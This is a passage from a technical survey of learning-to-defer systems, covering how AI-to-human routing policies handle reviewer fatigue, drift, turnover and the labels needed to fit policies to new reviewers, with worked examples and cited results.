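If a reviewer's accuracy declines, tailoring does harm only once the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. If R1's accuracy on B1 drops from 95% to 90%, tailoring gains 5 correct decisions per 1,000 instead of 10. At 80%, R1's policy makes 5 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than the average-reviewer policy. The effect is milder when a reviewer improves. If R1 became as good as R2 on B2, the old policy would miss 10 correct decisions per 1,000 by leaving those cases with the AI, but it would make no more errors than before.

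The policy can itself tire the reviewer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already deferred to them in the session. Accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. One simulated reviewer starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. After the peak, each deferral makes the reviewer less reliable on later cases, so a fixed policy that keeps deferring to a tiring reviewer speeds up the decline.

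Zhang and colleagues trained a policy that considers both the case and the reviewer's workload so far, within limits on the total number of deferrals. At equal coverage, it was more accurate than existing methods on all four datasets. The result depends on reviewers tiring roughly as the study assumed, following its fatigue curve and not recovering during a session.

The average-reviewer policy can itself go out of date when the pool's mix changes because experienced staff retire, newcomers arrive or managers reallocate shifts. Suppose R1 goes from half of the shifts to four in five. The average reviewer is now right on 90% of B1 cases, so an updated average-reviewer policy would defer them. Compared with the old policy, it would gain 10 correct decisions per 1,000 on R1's shifts and lose 15 per 1,000 on R2's. Weighted by each reviewer's share of shifts, that is a net gain of 5 per 1,000.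 If the operator made that update and R1 then went back to half of the shifts, deferring B1 would lose a net 2.5 per 1,000.

These shifts are usually smaller than a handover. If a pool with no newcomers became 30% newcomers, all with the detection rate that Chen measured, its average detection rate would fall by about 4 points. When a typical newcomer replaces a typical experienced reader, the rate falls by more than 13 points.

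Finally, no reviewer may be available, for instance at night or during a sudden peak in volume. The deferred cases must then wait, or the AI must decide them. If the AI decides them in the example, it gets 85 of the 100 B1 cases right and the total returns to 946. The gain disappears but there is no loss, provided the AI is as good on B1 as the example assumes.

### When the classifier cannot cover for an absent reviewer

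That assumption can fail if the developer trained the classifier jointly with the deferral policy. The classifier receives no correction on cases that the system defers during training, so it learns little about them. Leitão and colleagues object to this brittleness. In their fraud example, if the analysts were absent, the classifier would have to decide roughly 50 of every 1,000 purchases itself, and those are the hardest ones and the ones it has learned least about.

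Suppose joint training with R1 had left the AI only 50% accurate on B1. This weakness has no effect while R1 is on duty, because R1 decides those cases. The AI gets 50 of them right instead of 85 when R1 is absent. Those 35 extra errors per 1,000 are more than twice the loss when R2 replaces R1.

The objection applies more to some training losses than to others. It fits the original loss from Madras and colleagues, which doesn't count the classifier's error on deferred cases. The loss from Mozannar and Sontag has a term that trains the classifier on every case, including those the system will defer, so in principle an operator could ignore the deferral score and let the classifier decide every case.

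The brittleness returns if the developer reduces the weight of that term on cases the reviewer gets right. Mozannar and Sontag found a 6.4-point advantage for joint training only when they set this weight to zero. That setting gained the most from a specialised classifier, but it also leaves the classifier least able to handle those cases if the reviewer can't.

Leitão and colleagues suggest staged training as the remedy, with only the rejector fitted to the available people. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives a practical reason for this approach, which is that operators often start with a large pre-trained model that would be prohibitively expensive to retrain. Its staged method has consistency guarantees for a classifier that may abstain. Staged training loses little accuracy if the classifier is much richer than the rejector,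 according to the bound from Charusaie and colleagues.

This works well when a reviewer is absent, and for most operators that is enough reason to choose a general classifier. It doesn't help when R2 replaces R1, because R1's rejector will still send B1 cases to R2, and fitting a new rejector requires labels from R2.

### A policy that follows the reviewer's drift

Mou and colleagues built a policy for a reviewer whose accuracy changes during a session or a working week. They assume that the task stays the same and only the person changes, so only the rejector needs information about time. They tested two versions. The per-step version has a separate deferral score for each position in the session, such as the tenth image. The history-based version uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of past cases. The network's inputs are the current case and whether the reviewer's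 last observed answer was right.

In training, the network receives a result after every case showing whether the reviewer was right. In use, it receives a result only for deferred cases, and keeps the last one when the AI decides a case. The comparison policy was trained on all of the reviewer's answers without their order, so it is fitted to that reviewer's average skill over the session.

For the image test, the researchers chose three of the 18 CIFAR-10H annotators with large declines. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, and then declined and partly recovered. They turned each annotator's record into an accuracy curve with 50 steps and simulated a reviewer whose accuracy followed it.

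| Annotator | Policy fitted to average skill | Per-step version | History-based version | Gain from history-based version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 3.32 |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 2.15 |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 0.92 |

The gains come from deferring more while the annotator is accurate and less when their accuracy drops. They depend little on the record of right and wrong answers. Without that record during the test, the history-based version lost at most 0.36 points and still beat the comparison policy by 2.96, 2.11 and 0.87 points. It had learned in training when each annotator's accuracy tends to drop, so it could predict most of the change from the position in the session. An operator could get much of this benefit from a fixed schedule if the reviewer's pattern is known and repeats.

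The researchers also replayed the annotators' real answers. A simulated reviewer is equally likely to be wrong on any image at a given step, while real people make more mistakes on hard images. The history-based version gained 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). Only the first two gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The replay shows that the gains persist when the mistakes are realistic. But it uses the same 200 answers per person from which the researchers derived the accuracy curves for training, so it can't show that an annotator's accuracy would decline at the same point in another session.

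The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. No dataset records one radiologist's accuracy on such images over time, so the researchers based the pattern of drift on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. That study measured how closely each preliminary report matched the version senior staff approved. Agreement fell during the day and recovered somewhat around midday, but the recovery was smaller towards the end of the week.

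Mou and colleagues scored this test by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with a finding receives a higher score than one without it, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. With a separate model for each weekday, the per-step version raised the average over the 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.837, and the history-based version raised it to 0.836. With a drift pattern from emergency-department trainees, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.807 for the per-step version and 0.806 for the history-based one. The gains were largest where the classifier was weak. For fractures, the per-step version raised AUROC from 0.736 to 0.809 under the weekday pattern.

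These X-ray gains come from what the researchers describe as a stress test, so they don't estimate the gains with real radiologists. The researchers first let the simulated radiologist's accuracy drift between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range that three individual radiologists had shown on five CheXpert findings. That drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They then amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. The unamplified result may be more useful to an operator. With that classifier and a realistic range of skill, tracking the radiologist's fatigue would not have changed the routing.

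For hate speech, the researchers used 24,783 tweets, grouped in blocks of ten, with each tweet classified as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They invented three accuracy curves for the reviewer, all of which cross the classifier's accuracy of about 88%. With a reviewer whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the history-based version raised system accuracy from 90.70% to 92.05%. With one who warmed up and then tired, system accuracy rose from 91.14% to 92.48%, and with one who improved with practice, from 93.03% to 93.90%. The per-step version raised system accuracy by less in all three cases. No moderators took part, and the researchers describe the curves as stylised test cases not fitted to any annotator.

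Mou and colleagues also tested what happens when a reviewer departs from the learned pattern. On the image task, they lowered the reviewer's accuracy by 15 points for five steps. During the dip, the history-based version's gains shrank to 2.43 points for annotator 454, 0.74 for annotator 1004 and 0.15 for annotator 54. The record of recent answers became more useful, adding up to 0.58 points. In another test, they extended the session ten steps beyond the 50 used in training. With annotator 54's accuracy 10 points lower than at the end of training, the history-based version did 1.58 points worse than the policy fitted to average skill. An adaptive policy can therefore also be mismatched to its reviewer, for example when someone works past the usual end of a shift.

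### How long a change stays hidden

To notice a change that the rota doesn't show, the operator has to compare the reviewer's answers with the correct ones. In routine work, the reviewer answers only deferred cases, and the correct answers often become known late, or sometimes never. Leitão and colleagues point out that a fraud team can find out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. An analyst who grows tired and declines too many honest customers therefore leaves no record of those mistakes.

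The number of verified cases needed to detect a fall in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets the rate of false alarms and $z_\beta$ the chance of catching a real fall. For a 5% one-sided test with 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842. To detect a fall from 95% to 80%, the operator needs about 22 verified cases, since $(0.695/0.15)^2=21.5$.

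This normal approximation somewhat underestimates the number of cases needed when the numbers are this small. An exact binomial calculation gives 27 cases, with an alarm at four or more errors. The approximation is good enough to show how the requirement grows when the fall is smaller or when staff verify fewer cases. In the table, the AI defers one case in ten, as R1's policy does.

| R1's accuracy on B1 falls from 95% to | Verified B1 cases needed | Total cases arriving meanwhile, if staff verify every deferred case | The same, if staff verify one deferred case in ten |
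|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 85% | 44 | 440 | 4,400 |
| 80% | 22 | 220 | 2,200 |
| 70% | 9 | 90 | 900 |

The smallest fall takes longest to detect, but it is harmless in this example because R1 at 90% still beats the AI. The 70% row has the same accuracy as R2, so it shows how long an unannounced handover to R2 would go undetected. If staff verify one deferred case in ten, about 900 cases arrive before there is enough evidence, and the mismatch causes about 14 extra errors among them. Any delay in learning the correct answers adds another 15 errors per 1,000 cases that arrive in the meantime. If outcomes take three months to arrive, most of the extra errors come from that delay.

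The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test. Checking 20 reviewers on two types of case takes 40 tests, so a monthly check would produce about two false alarms each time even if no reviewer had changed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more verified cases to detect a real change.

A reviewer's recovery is harder to detect than a decline. If R1 tires and the system responds by keeping all B1 cases, it gets no more answers from R1 on that type, so it can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem for systems that rarely defer, and suggest deferring a case now and then to check.

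Such checks lose few correct decisions but take a long time to detect a change. Suppose R1 is at 80% on B1 and the system still sends R1 one B1 case in ten. Since the AI is right on 85%, the system loses half a correct decision per 1,000 cases on average. If R1 then returns to 95%, the same test needs about 32 verified answers to detect the improvement, and they take 3,200 cases to collect. Over that time, the AI decides 288 B1 cases and gets about 29 fewer right than R1 would have.

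*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* builds this kind of exploration into the learning method. In each round, the system usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability it picks at random from all possible answers and available reviewers. It then learns only whether the chosen action was right. The theoretical guarantee depends on this randomness. In a clinic, the method would occasionally produce a random diagnosis, so an operator would have to limit the randomness to choosing who decides the case.

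The operator can also learn about one reviewer from another if their performance tends to rise and fall together. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, separate changes that affect every expert from changes that affect only one. In their model, seeing one expert's forecast reduces the variance for another's by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance. They tested the model on forecasting tasks without human reviewers. With human reviewers, it might detect that a new scanner has made everyone's readings worse, but a colleague's results carry little information about whether R1 slept badly.

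A test set avoids the problem of missing answers because the reviewer judges cases that the organiser has chosen and already knows the answers to. All UK breast-screening readers must take part in one such scheme, PERFORMS. It offers sets of 60 cases twice a year, with a high proportion of difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*).

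These scores are also related to performance in daily work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared them with the cancer detection and recall rates of 447 readers in practice. Readers who did poorly on both measures had lower test scores than those with high detection rates. The real-life rates covered three years, while a reader can complete a test set in a single round. Sixty cases are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 80% on the whole set, though perhaps not on one type of case within it. Testing every six months can reveal a lasting decline or a slow improvement, but not whether a reader is tired on a particular afternoon.

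### Falling back to the average-reviewer policy

The average-reviewer policy is the natural default until the operator knows the new reviewer's skill, because it needs no information about who is on duty. The system can switch to it when an unfamiliar reviewer logs in, no name is available, or a check raises an alarm. In the example, accuracy returns to 946 correct decisions per 1,000 as soon as the system switches, so the mismatch causes losses only before then.

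The switch can be gradual. The adjusted score from the previous section moves each reviewer's measured accuracy towards the pool average, and moves it further when the measurement is based on fewer cases. With no cases, the adjusted score is the pool average, so a new reviewer automatically gets the average-reviewer policy. With the figures from that section, a reviewer's own record has half the weight after about 51 cases of a type. To track a reviewer whose skill changes, the operator can count only recent cases, but this makes the estimate noisier.

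The fallback to an average-reviewer policy works poorly if joint training has left the classifier weak on the cases it must take back. Its estimate of the average can also be out of date if the pool has changed, and a new reviewer may be much weaker than the average. Suppose the pool averages 90% on some type of case, the AI scores 85% and the new reviewer 75%. The average-reviewer policy defers these cases, so 10 fewer in every 100 are decided correctly than if the AI had kept them. If the old tailored policy also deferred them, $\Lambda$ is zero, because the formula counts only the harm that tailoring adds. When a reviewer has no track record, an operator in a high-stakes setting may prefer to leave such cases with the AI or ask for a second reading.

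Every method of detecting a change in a reviewer's skill requires a record of their mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for the deferral decision. They also note that a system that wrongly classifies a reviewer as unreliable will take cases away from that reviewer and so reduce human oversight, and they want reviewers to be able to override the system.

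Individual records of this kind already exist in some professions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*, describe a national database of quality results for all breast-screening staff in England. They used data from 582 screeners who had consented. The PERFORMS scheme gives readers their own test results to help them improve.

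A deferral system could produce a far more detailed record, showing for example that a moderator's accuracy drops after three o'clock on Fridays. The operator can limit other uses of this record by deleting all but the most recent results and by keeping managers' access separate from the routing system. The average-reviewer policy needs only the pool's combined accuracy on each type of case, without names.

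## Labels and retraining for each new reviewer

An operator can use the average-reviewer policy when a new reviewer joins and leave it in place. To tailor the policy, the operator needs that person's answers on cases where the correct answer is known, including cases the AI would normally decide itself. Collecting these answers takes the reviewer away from other work, and the operator has to repeat this for each new reviewer.

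### How many answers an estimate takes

To estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers. For an accuracy near 85% and a margin of 5 points, that is $3.84\times0.1275/0.0025$, or 196 answers per case type. If the type makes up 10% of the flow and the operator draws cases at random, the reviewer has to judge about 1,960 cases to produce those 196.

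| Margin (points) | Answers needed per type | Random cases, if the type is 10% of the flow | Random cases, if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 490 | 2,450 |
| 5 | 196 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 545 | 5,450 | 27,250 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 12,250 | 61,250 |

At two minutes a case, one reviewer needs 65 hours to review 1,960 cases. If the operator instead selects 196 cases of the right type from an archive, the reviewer needs six and a half hours. In the worked example with two hard types, B1 and B2, 392 selected cases replace 1,960 random ones. But selection only works for types the operator has already defined, and a random sample can reveal a weakness nobody thought to look for.

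How precisely the operator must measure a reviewer's accuracy depends on how far it is from the AI's. R1 is 10 points better than the AI on B1, so about 50 answers would usually reveal the difference. Small gaps are rarely worth measuring. If the gap were 2 points, the operator would need over 1,200 answers to gain two correct decisions in every 100 cases of that type.

Once a panel has agreed on the true answers for 392 archive cases, every later reviewer can judge the same set. Each reviewer's own answers apply only to that reviewer, and only for a while. As Mou and colleagues point out, standard learning to defer treats a reviewer's skill as fixed, so a reviewer whose skill drifts has to be measured again.

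### Why routine records do not supply them

Leitão and colleagues argue that fitting a deferral policy to the human decisions a working system records doesn't work, even when there are thousands of them. Learning to defer requires the reviewer's answer on every training case, but the system records answers only on the cases it deferred. For example, a fraud team hired to check the hardest 5% of purchases can't also review the other 95%.

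Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling the gaps with predictions from a model of the reviewer, trained on the cases the reviewer did judge. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the judged and unjudged cases differ in kind, as they do whenever the system chose which ones to defer. Analysts see the purchases the system was unsure about, so their records contain little evidence of how well they would judge the others.

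Suppose half of the B1 images are blurred and half are clear, and the current policy defers only the blurred ones. A reviewer is right on 80% of the blurred images and would be right on 97% of the clear ones. The AI is right on 90% of the clear ones. The reviewer's records cover only blurred images, so a model fitted to them may well predict 80% accuracy on clear images too and leave those to the AI. The system then makes 7 fewer correct decisions per 100 clear images than the reviewer would. Because it never defers a clear image, it never collects the data needed to correct the mistake.

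Leitão and colleagues conclude that the same problem prevents an operator from introducing learning to defer as an improvement to an existing deferral system, or updating it later with the data it generates. Methods that model several reviewers separately need even more labels, because they require an answer from every reviewer on every case. If five analysts all review each deferred purchase, the team gets through a fifth as many purchases as it would with one analyst on each.

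Leitão and colleagues expect staged training to remove the need for a human answer on every training case. It does reduce the number of answers needed, but not the bias, since the sample still has to include cases that the AI now keeps.

### Fitting a policy from 50 to 140 answers

Tailor and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed from a new reviewer by first training on data from other reviewers. They assume that the new reviewer comes from the same population as those reviewers, as radiologists with similar training and certification might. They tested two ways of using a context set, a sample of the new reviewer's decisions, to work out how that person differs from the others.

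Fine-tuning starts from the average-reviewer policy. When a new reviewer arrives, the operator runs a few steps of gradient descent on the reviewer's context set, which moves the policy towards that person. The researchers adjusted only the final layers of the network and used validation data to choose the number of steps, from 1 to 20.

The alternative leaves the trained weights alone and gives the policy a description of the reviewer:

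1. The main image network converts each context image into a list of features.
2. An encoder combines those features with the true answer and the reviewer's answer, and converts the result into 128 numbers.
3. The encoder averages these numbers over the context set to produce the description. With an attention mechanism, images that resemble the current case count for more in the average.
4. A small rejector network takes the description and the current image's features, and returns a deferral score to compare with the classifier's scores.

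The encoder gained more than fine-tuning did when the simulated reviewers differed most. The version with attention also did better than fine-tuning in the test with hidden differences between reviewers.

The main burden of adapting a deferral policy to a new reviewer is collecting that reviewer's answers, since the computing takes little time. Tailor and colleagues timed fine-tuning at 248 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with 10 seconds for a policy that doesn't adapt. But they drew a new reviewer for every batch of eight images, so the extra time covers 625 adaptations, or about 0.4 seconds each.

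The size of the context set also leaves out most of the answers needed to teach the policy how reviewers vary. The traffic-sign experiment had ten training reviewers and 10,000 training images, so having every reviewer judge every image would take 100,000 answers. Simulated reviewers can provide these without human work. The training loss allows different people to judge different images, so a real team could split the work, but Tailor and colleagues don't report how much accuracy this would lose.

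A set of 50 was enough in these experiments, though one case type can need 196 answers, partly because the simulated reviewers' accuracy varied so much between classes. Fifty CIFAR-10 images contain about five from each class. In the most varied population, a reviewer was perfect on one class and right on 19% of images in any other, counting lucky guesses. Someone with 19% accuracy gets all five right about once in 4,000 attempts, so five images are nearly always enough to identify the specialism. Real reviewers might differ much less, with one at 95% and another at 85%. The 95% reviewer gets all five right 77% of the time and the 85% reviewer 44% of the time, so a perfect score on five images is weak evidence of which one the operator has.

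The context set must also resemble the cases that arise in practice. Tailor and colleagues drew theirs from the same data as the test images, so it was representative. A hospital that built its context set from old textbook cases would overestimate every reviewer's accuracy on hard images. A set taken from the reviewer's recent deferred cases would bring back the missing-data problem. Even a random set of 50 cases has a 36% chance of containing none of a type that makes up 2% of all cases, so the operator should set a minimum number of cases for each type that matters.

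If a newcomer has no context set, a fine-tuned system stays with the average-reviewer policy. A system that uses the encoder has no guaranteed behavior when the set is empty. In the one test of this, on CIFAR-10, it almost stopped deferring, and coverage rose to nearly 99%. Tailor and colleagues call this safe because the system has no information about the available person, but whether it is safe depends on the AI. In the melanoma calculation, never deferring would lower accuracy on Doctor B's shifts from 93% to 90%.

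The description of this test is also inconsistent. The appendix describes the reviewers as the most varied population but gives a setting of 0.95, which elsewhere in the paper means reviewers who are almost interchangeable and right about 96% of the time. Refusing to defer to such reviewers could easily lower accuracy. An operator who uses the encoder can avoid the question by switching to a separate average-reviewer policy whenever the context set is empty, as Tailor and colleagues also suggest.

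Limiting deferrals can also remove the encoder's advantage. When the researchers capped the share of cases the system could defer, fine-tuning remained competitive with the average-reviewer policy across the populations they tested. On traffic signs and skin lesions, the encoder was competitive only when reviewers differed most. An operator with little reviewer time and a fairly uniform team may therefore do better with fine-tuning, the simpler method.

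Tailor and colleagues mention that the policy could also take ordinary facts about a reviewer, such as years in practice and certifications, which require no answers from the reviewer. The gap between new and experienced readers in UK breast screening suggests that such facts are somewhat informative. The policy can use them to lower its estimate for a newcomer on the first day, but it can't use them to identify which cases that particular person gets wrong.

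### Newcomers unlike the training pool

Every method that borrows from other reviewers depends on the newcomer being similar to them. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies one way the encoder fails when the newcomer is different. The encoder handles information about each class in a fixed position, so the rejector can learn rules about particular classes instead of skill. If everyone in the training pool who deserved many deferrals was strong on melanoma, the network may learn to defer to reviewers who are strong on melanoma. A newcomer who is strong on a different type of lesion then gets the wrong cases, even if the context set shows that strength clearly.

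The proposed remedy is to estimate the reviewer's skill class by class, then hide the class names from the rejector. The estimate uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The operator starts with a distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ for a reviewer's accuracy on a class. If the reviewer judges $n$ context cases of that class and gets $t$ right, the distribution becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+t,\;\beta+n-t)$, with mean

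$$\mu=\frac{\alpha+t}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

This corrects for luck, as the adjusted score did earlier. A pool with an average accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points corresponds to $\alpha=42.5$ and $\beta=7.5$. If a reviewer gets 19 of 20 cases right, their estimated accuracy is $61.5/70$, or 88%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

Papernotes' *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, an online summary of the paper, describes the remaining steps. For each case, the system identifies the AI's preferred class and the class on which this reviewer seems strongest. The rejector then receives six numbers: the AI's confidence in each of those two classes, and the mean and variance of the reviewer's estimated accuracy on each. It learns rules such as deferring when the AI is unsure of its answer and the reviewer is reliably good at that class. Renaming every class consistently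 would not change the decision.

The method also needs fewer answers from the training pool. The encoder's training uses every reviewer's answer on every training image, while this method calculates its training signal from the context sets alone. On a collection of blood-cell images, that means 120 answers per reviewer instead of 11,959. The training signal also lowers uncertain estimates by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. With a multiple of one, the reviewer who got 19 of 20 right would count as 84% accurate. Papernotes reports that the system deferred too often without this correction.

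The figures below are second-hand, taken from the same summary. Each is system accuracy averaged over different limits on the share of cases deferred, for reviewers whose skill varies widely between classes. The comparison is with the better of two versions of Tailor and colleagues' encoder.

| Test | New reviewers | Identity-free method | Encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Like the training pool | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
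| Skin lesions | Unlike it | 0.77 | 0.73 | +0.04 |
| Blood cells | Like the training pool | 0.81 | 0.78 | +0.03 |
| Blood cells | Unlike it | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| Everyday photographs, human annotators | Unlike it | 0.66 | 0.63 | +0.03 |

On both medical collections, the encoder lost 4 or 5 points when the reviewers were unfamiliar, and the identity-free method lost 1 to 3. The medical reviewers were simulated, but the photograph test used answers from real people and still showed an improvement. None of these comparisons includes an average-reviewer policy, so an operator can't use them to judge whether adapting was worthwhile. For simulated specialists with more stable skills, all the methods performed about equally.

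Hiding class names helps with only some kinds of unusual reviewers. The method estimates one accuracy per class, so it can't detect that a radiologist finds large fractures but misses small ones. An encoder with attention could detect this if the context set had enough similar images. The proof that class names don't matter applies only when classes are renamed consistently, and a new reviewer may differ from the pool in ways that aren't equivalent to renaming classes.

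Nor does it remove the need for data. The paper's guarantee of finding a reviewer's strongest class, as Papernotes gives it, requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

answers for each of $K$ classes, where $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy to be detected and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. For seven classes, a gap of 20 points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 282 answers per class, or nearly 2,000 altogether. Guarantees of this kind are cautious, and the experiments used far fewer answers. But it would be a mistake to assume that the guarantee covers a context set of 120.

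The starting estimate can be too high when a new reviewer is much less accurate than the pool. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of cases in some class, the pool averages 85%, and the new reviewer manages only 60%. With the prior above, and a record that matches the reviewer's true rate, the estimate stays above 75% until they have judged 34 cases of that class, so the system wrongly defers to them until then. With a weaker prior, the estimate would fall sooner but would also react more to luck. An operator who has reason to doubt a newcomer can also start from a lower mean.

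### Synthetic answers

Ramgolam and colleagues try to solve the shortage of reviewer answers by generating synthetic ones. They first train a model to predict, from a reviewer's context set and a new image, whether that reviewer would judge the image correctly. They use it to generate a right-or-wrong record for every training image, then train a context-aware deferral policy on the completed data. When a new reviewer arrives, the system turns a few of their labelled answers into a description of the reviewer, as Tailor and colleagues' encoder does.

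Generating synthetic answers for the items a reviewer hasn't judged gives the training procedure the complete data it requires, which helps when each reviewer has judged only a small part of the collection. It can't add information about the reviewer. If 50 real answers produce 10,000 synthetic ones, the estimate of that person's skill still has the precision of 50 answers plus whatever the model learned from other people. The later training stage may wrongly treat all 10,000 as equally reliable.

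A reviewer who is right on 85% of the images in a class has a 44% chance of judging five of them all correctly. A generator that extrapolated directly from those five judgments would mark the reviewer correct on every image in the class, and the resulting policy would defer all of those images, including many on which the AI is better. A good generator would move its predictions towards the pool's average, but it then relies on the new reviewer being typical of the pool.

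Leitão and colleagues' objection to filled-in answers also applies to this method. Unless the context set includes cases that the AI normally keeps, the generator has to extrapolate to exactly the cases where the new policy might differ from the old one.

### Asking only for the answers that matter

The figure of 196 answers is for estimating the reviewer's accuracy. To route cases, the operator only needs to know whether the reviewer is better than the AI, and can often find that out much sooner by checking after each answer and stopping when the result is clear.

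Suppose the AI is right on 85% of B1 cases. The operator tests whether the reviewer's accuracy is closer to 95% or to 75%, accepting a 5% chance of error either way. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 95% by $0.95/0.75$, and each wrong answer multiplies them by $0.05/0.25$. The operator stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. Thirteen right answers in a row are enough to settle on 95%. On average, the test takes about 20 answers for a reviewer at 95% and 15 for one at 75%. A reviewer close to 85% may be placed on either side, but this matters little because the reviewer and the AI are then about equally accurate.

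This procedure, known as a sequential probability ratio test, needs about a tenth as many answers as a 5-point estimate. It is less useful for small gaps, because separating reviewers 5 points above the AI from those 5 points below would take several times as many answers.

With several reviewers, the operator also has to choose whom to query. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) builds this choice into training, so that the method selects which reviewers to query on each case instead of querying all of them. In a simple version, the operator stops querying a reviewer about a type of case once that reviewer has proved much better or much worse than the AI on it. This saves few queries for a new reviewer, whose performance relative to the AI is still in doubt on every type. Choosing queries by early results can also misjudge a reviewer who starts with two unlucky errors, because the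 operator may never query that reviewer again to correct the impression.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training the deferral policy. It uses conformal prediction, in which the AI returns a set of plausible answers, sized to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. When several answers remain plausible, the system sends the case to the reviewer who is best at telling them apart, according to a small assessment set for each reviewer. Adding a reviewer requires only another assessment. On two datasets with several reviewers, the method matched or beat trained policies when data were scarce, using up to 91.3% fewer reviewer answers.

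That saving applies mainly to choosing between reviewers. The AI's uncertainty triggers the deferral, and the assessments then determine which reviewer receives the case. With only one reviewer on duty, the method is close to a confidence-only policy, and the operator would need to add a comparison between the AI and that reviewer.

### Learning from live cases

An operator can also skip the separate assessment and let the system learn about new reviewers while it works, by sending them cases. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the set of available reviewers can change from one case to the next, and the training loss excludes anyone who is absent. A new reviewer can therefore start at any time without a context set.

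The paper bounds the regret, which is the number of extra errors compared with the best policy of the kind it can learn. Over $T$ cases, with $n$ possible answers and $n_e$ reviewers, the regret grows no faster than $(n+n_e)\,T^{2/3}$. Averaged over cases, the bound shrinks with $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. If few cases are near-ties between the options, the bound grows only as $(n+n_e)\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes four times as many cases. With ten possible answers, going from 5 reviewers to 20 doubles the bound. The formulas leave out constant factors, so an operator can't use them to predict the number of errors.

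In the worked example, suppose R1 is new, the AI currently decides every case, and the system explores by deferring random cases to R1 until it has 196 answers on each of B1 and B2. This takes 1,960 deferrals, 1,568 of them on routine cases. R1 is 2 points worse than the AI on routine cases, 10 points better on B1 and 15 points worse on B2.

$$1{,}568\times(-0.02)+196\times0.10+196\times(-0.15)\approx-41$$

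The system makes about 41 extra errors to learn R1's skill. Restricting exploration to B1 and B2 reduces this to about 10. If the system explores on 2% of cases, collecting 1,960 random answers takes 98,000 cases, or more than three months at 1,000 a day. Using an archive set with known answers causes no live errors and takes days, so online learning makes most sense where such a set doesn't exist or goes out of date quickly.

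Live learning also requires someone to find out whether each explored decision was right. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* assumes this feedback arrives after every case. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns reviewers' accuracy from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases, which is closer to how a clinic or a fraud team works. Delay lengthens the early period because the system routes cases by an old estimate while it waits.

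### Refitting the rejector or retraining the classifier

The operator can use a new reviewer's answers to refit the rejector alone or to retrain the classifier as well. Refitting leaves the AI's answer to every case unchanged. The main difference between the two is how much the operator must check again, rather than computing time.

| Work for each new reviewer | Refit the rejector | Retrain the classifier jointly |
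|---|---|---|
| Collect the reviewer's answers | On a selected sample | Across the training collection |
| Test the AI on its own, including by patient or user group | Existing results stand if they cover every case the AI now keeps | Repeat in full |
| Check that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy | Existing results stand | Repeat |
| Measure system accuracy and coverage with this reviewer | Required | Required |
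| Check how many cases the reviewer will receive | Required | Required |
| Test the system with no reviewer available | Existing results stand | Repeat |
| Recheck other reviewers' policies | Not needed | Required if they share the classifier |

The condition on the AI's existing results is easy to overlook. If R2 takes over from R1 and the operator refits the rejector, the AI starts deciding B1 cases that R1 used to decide. The AI's answers haven't changed, but nobody has recently observed its performance on these cases. The original validation must therefore have included enough B1 cases to justify giving them to the AI.

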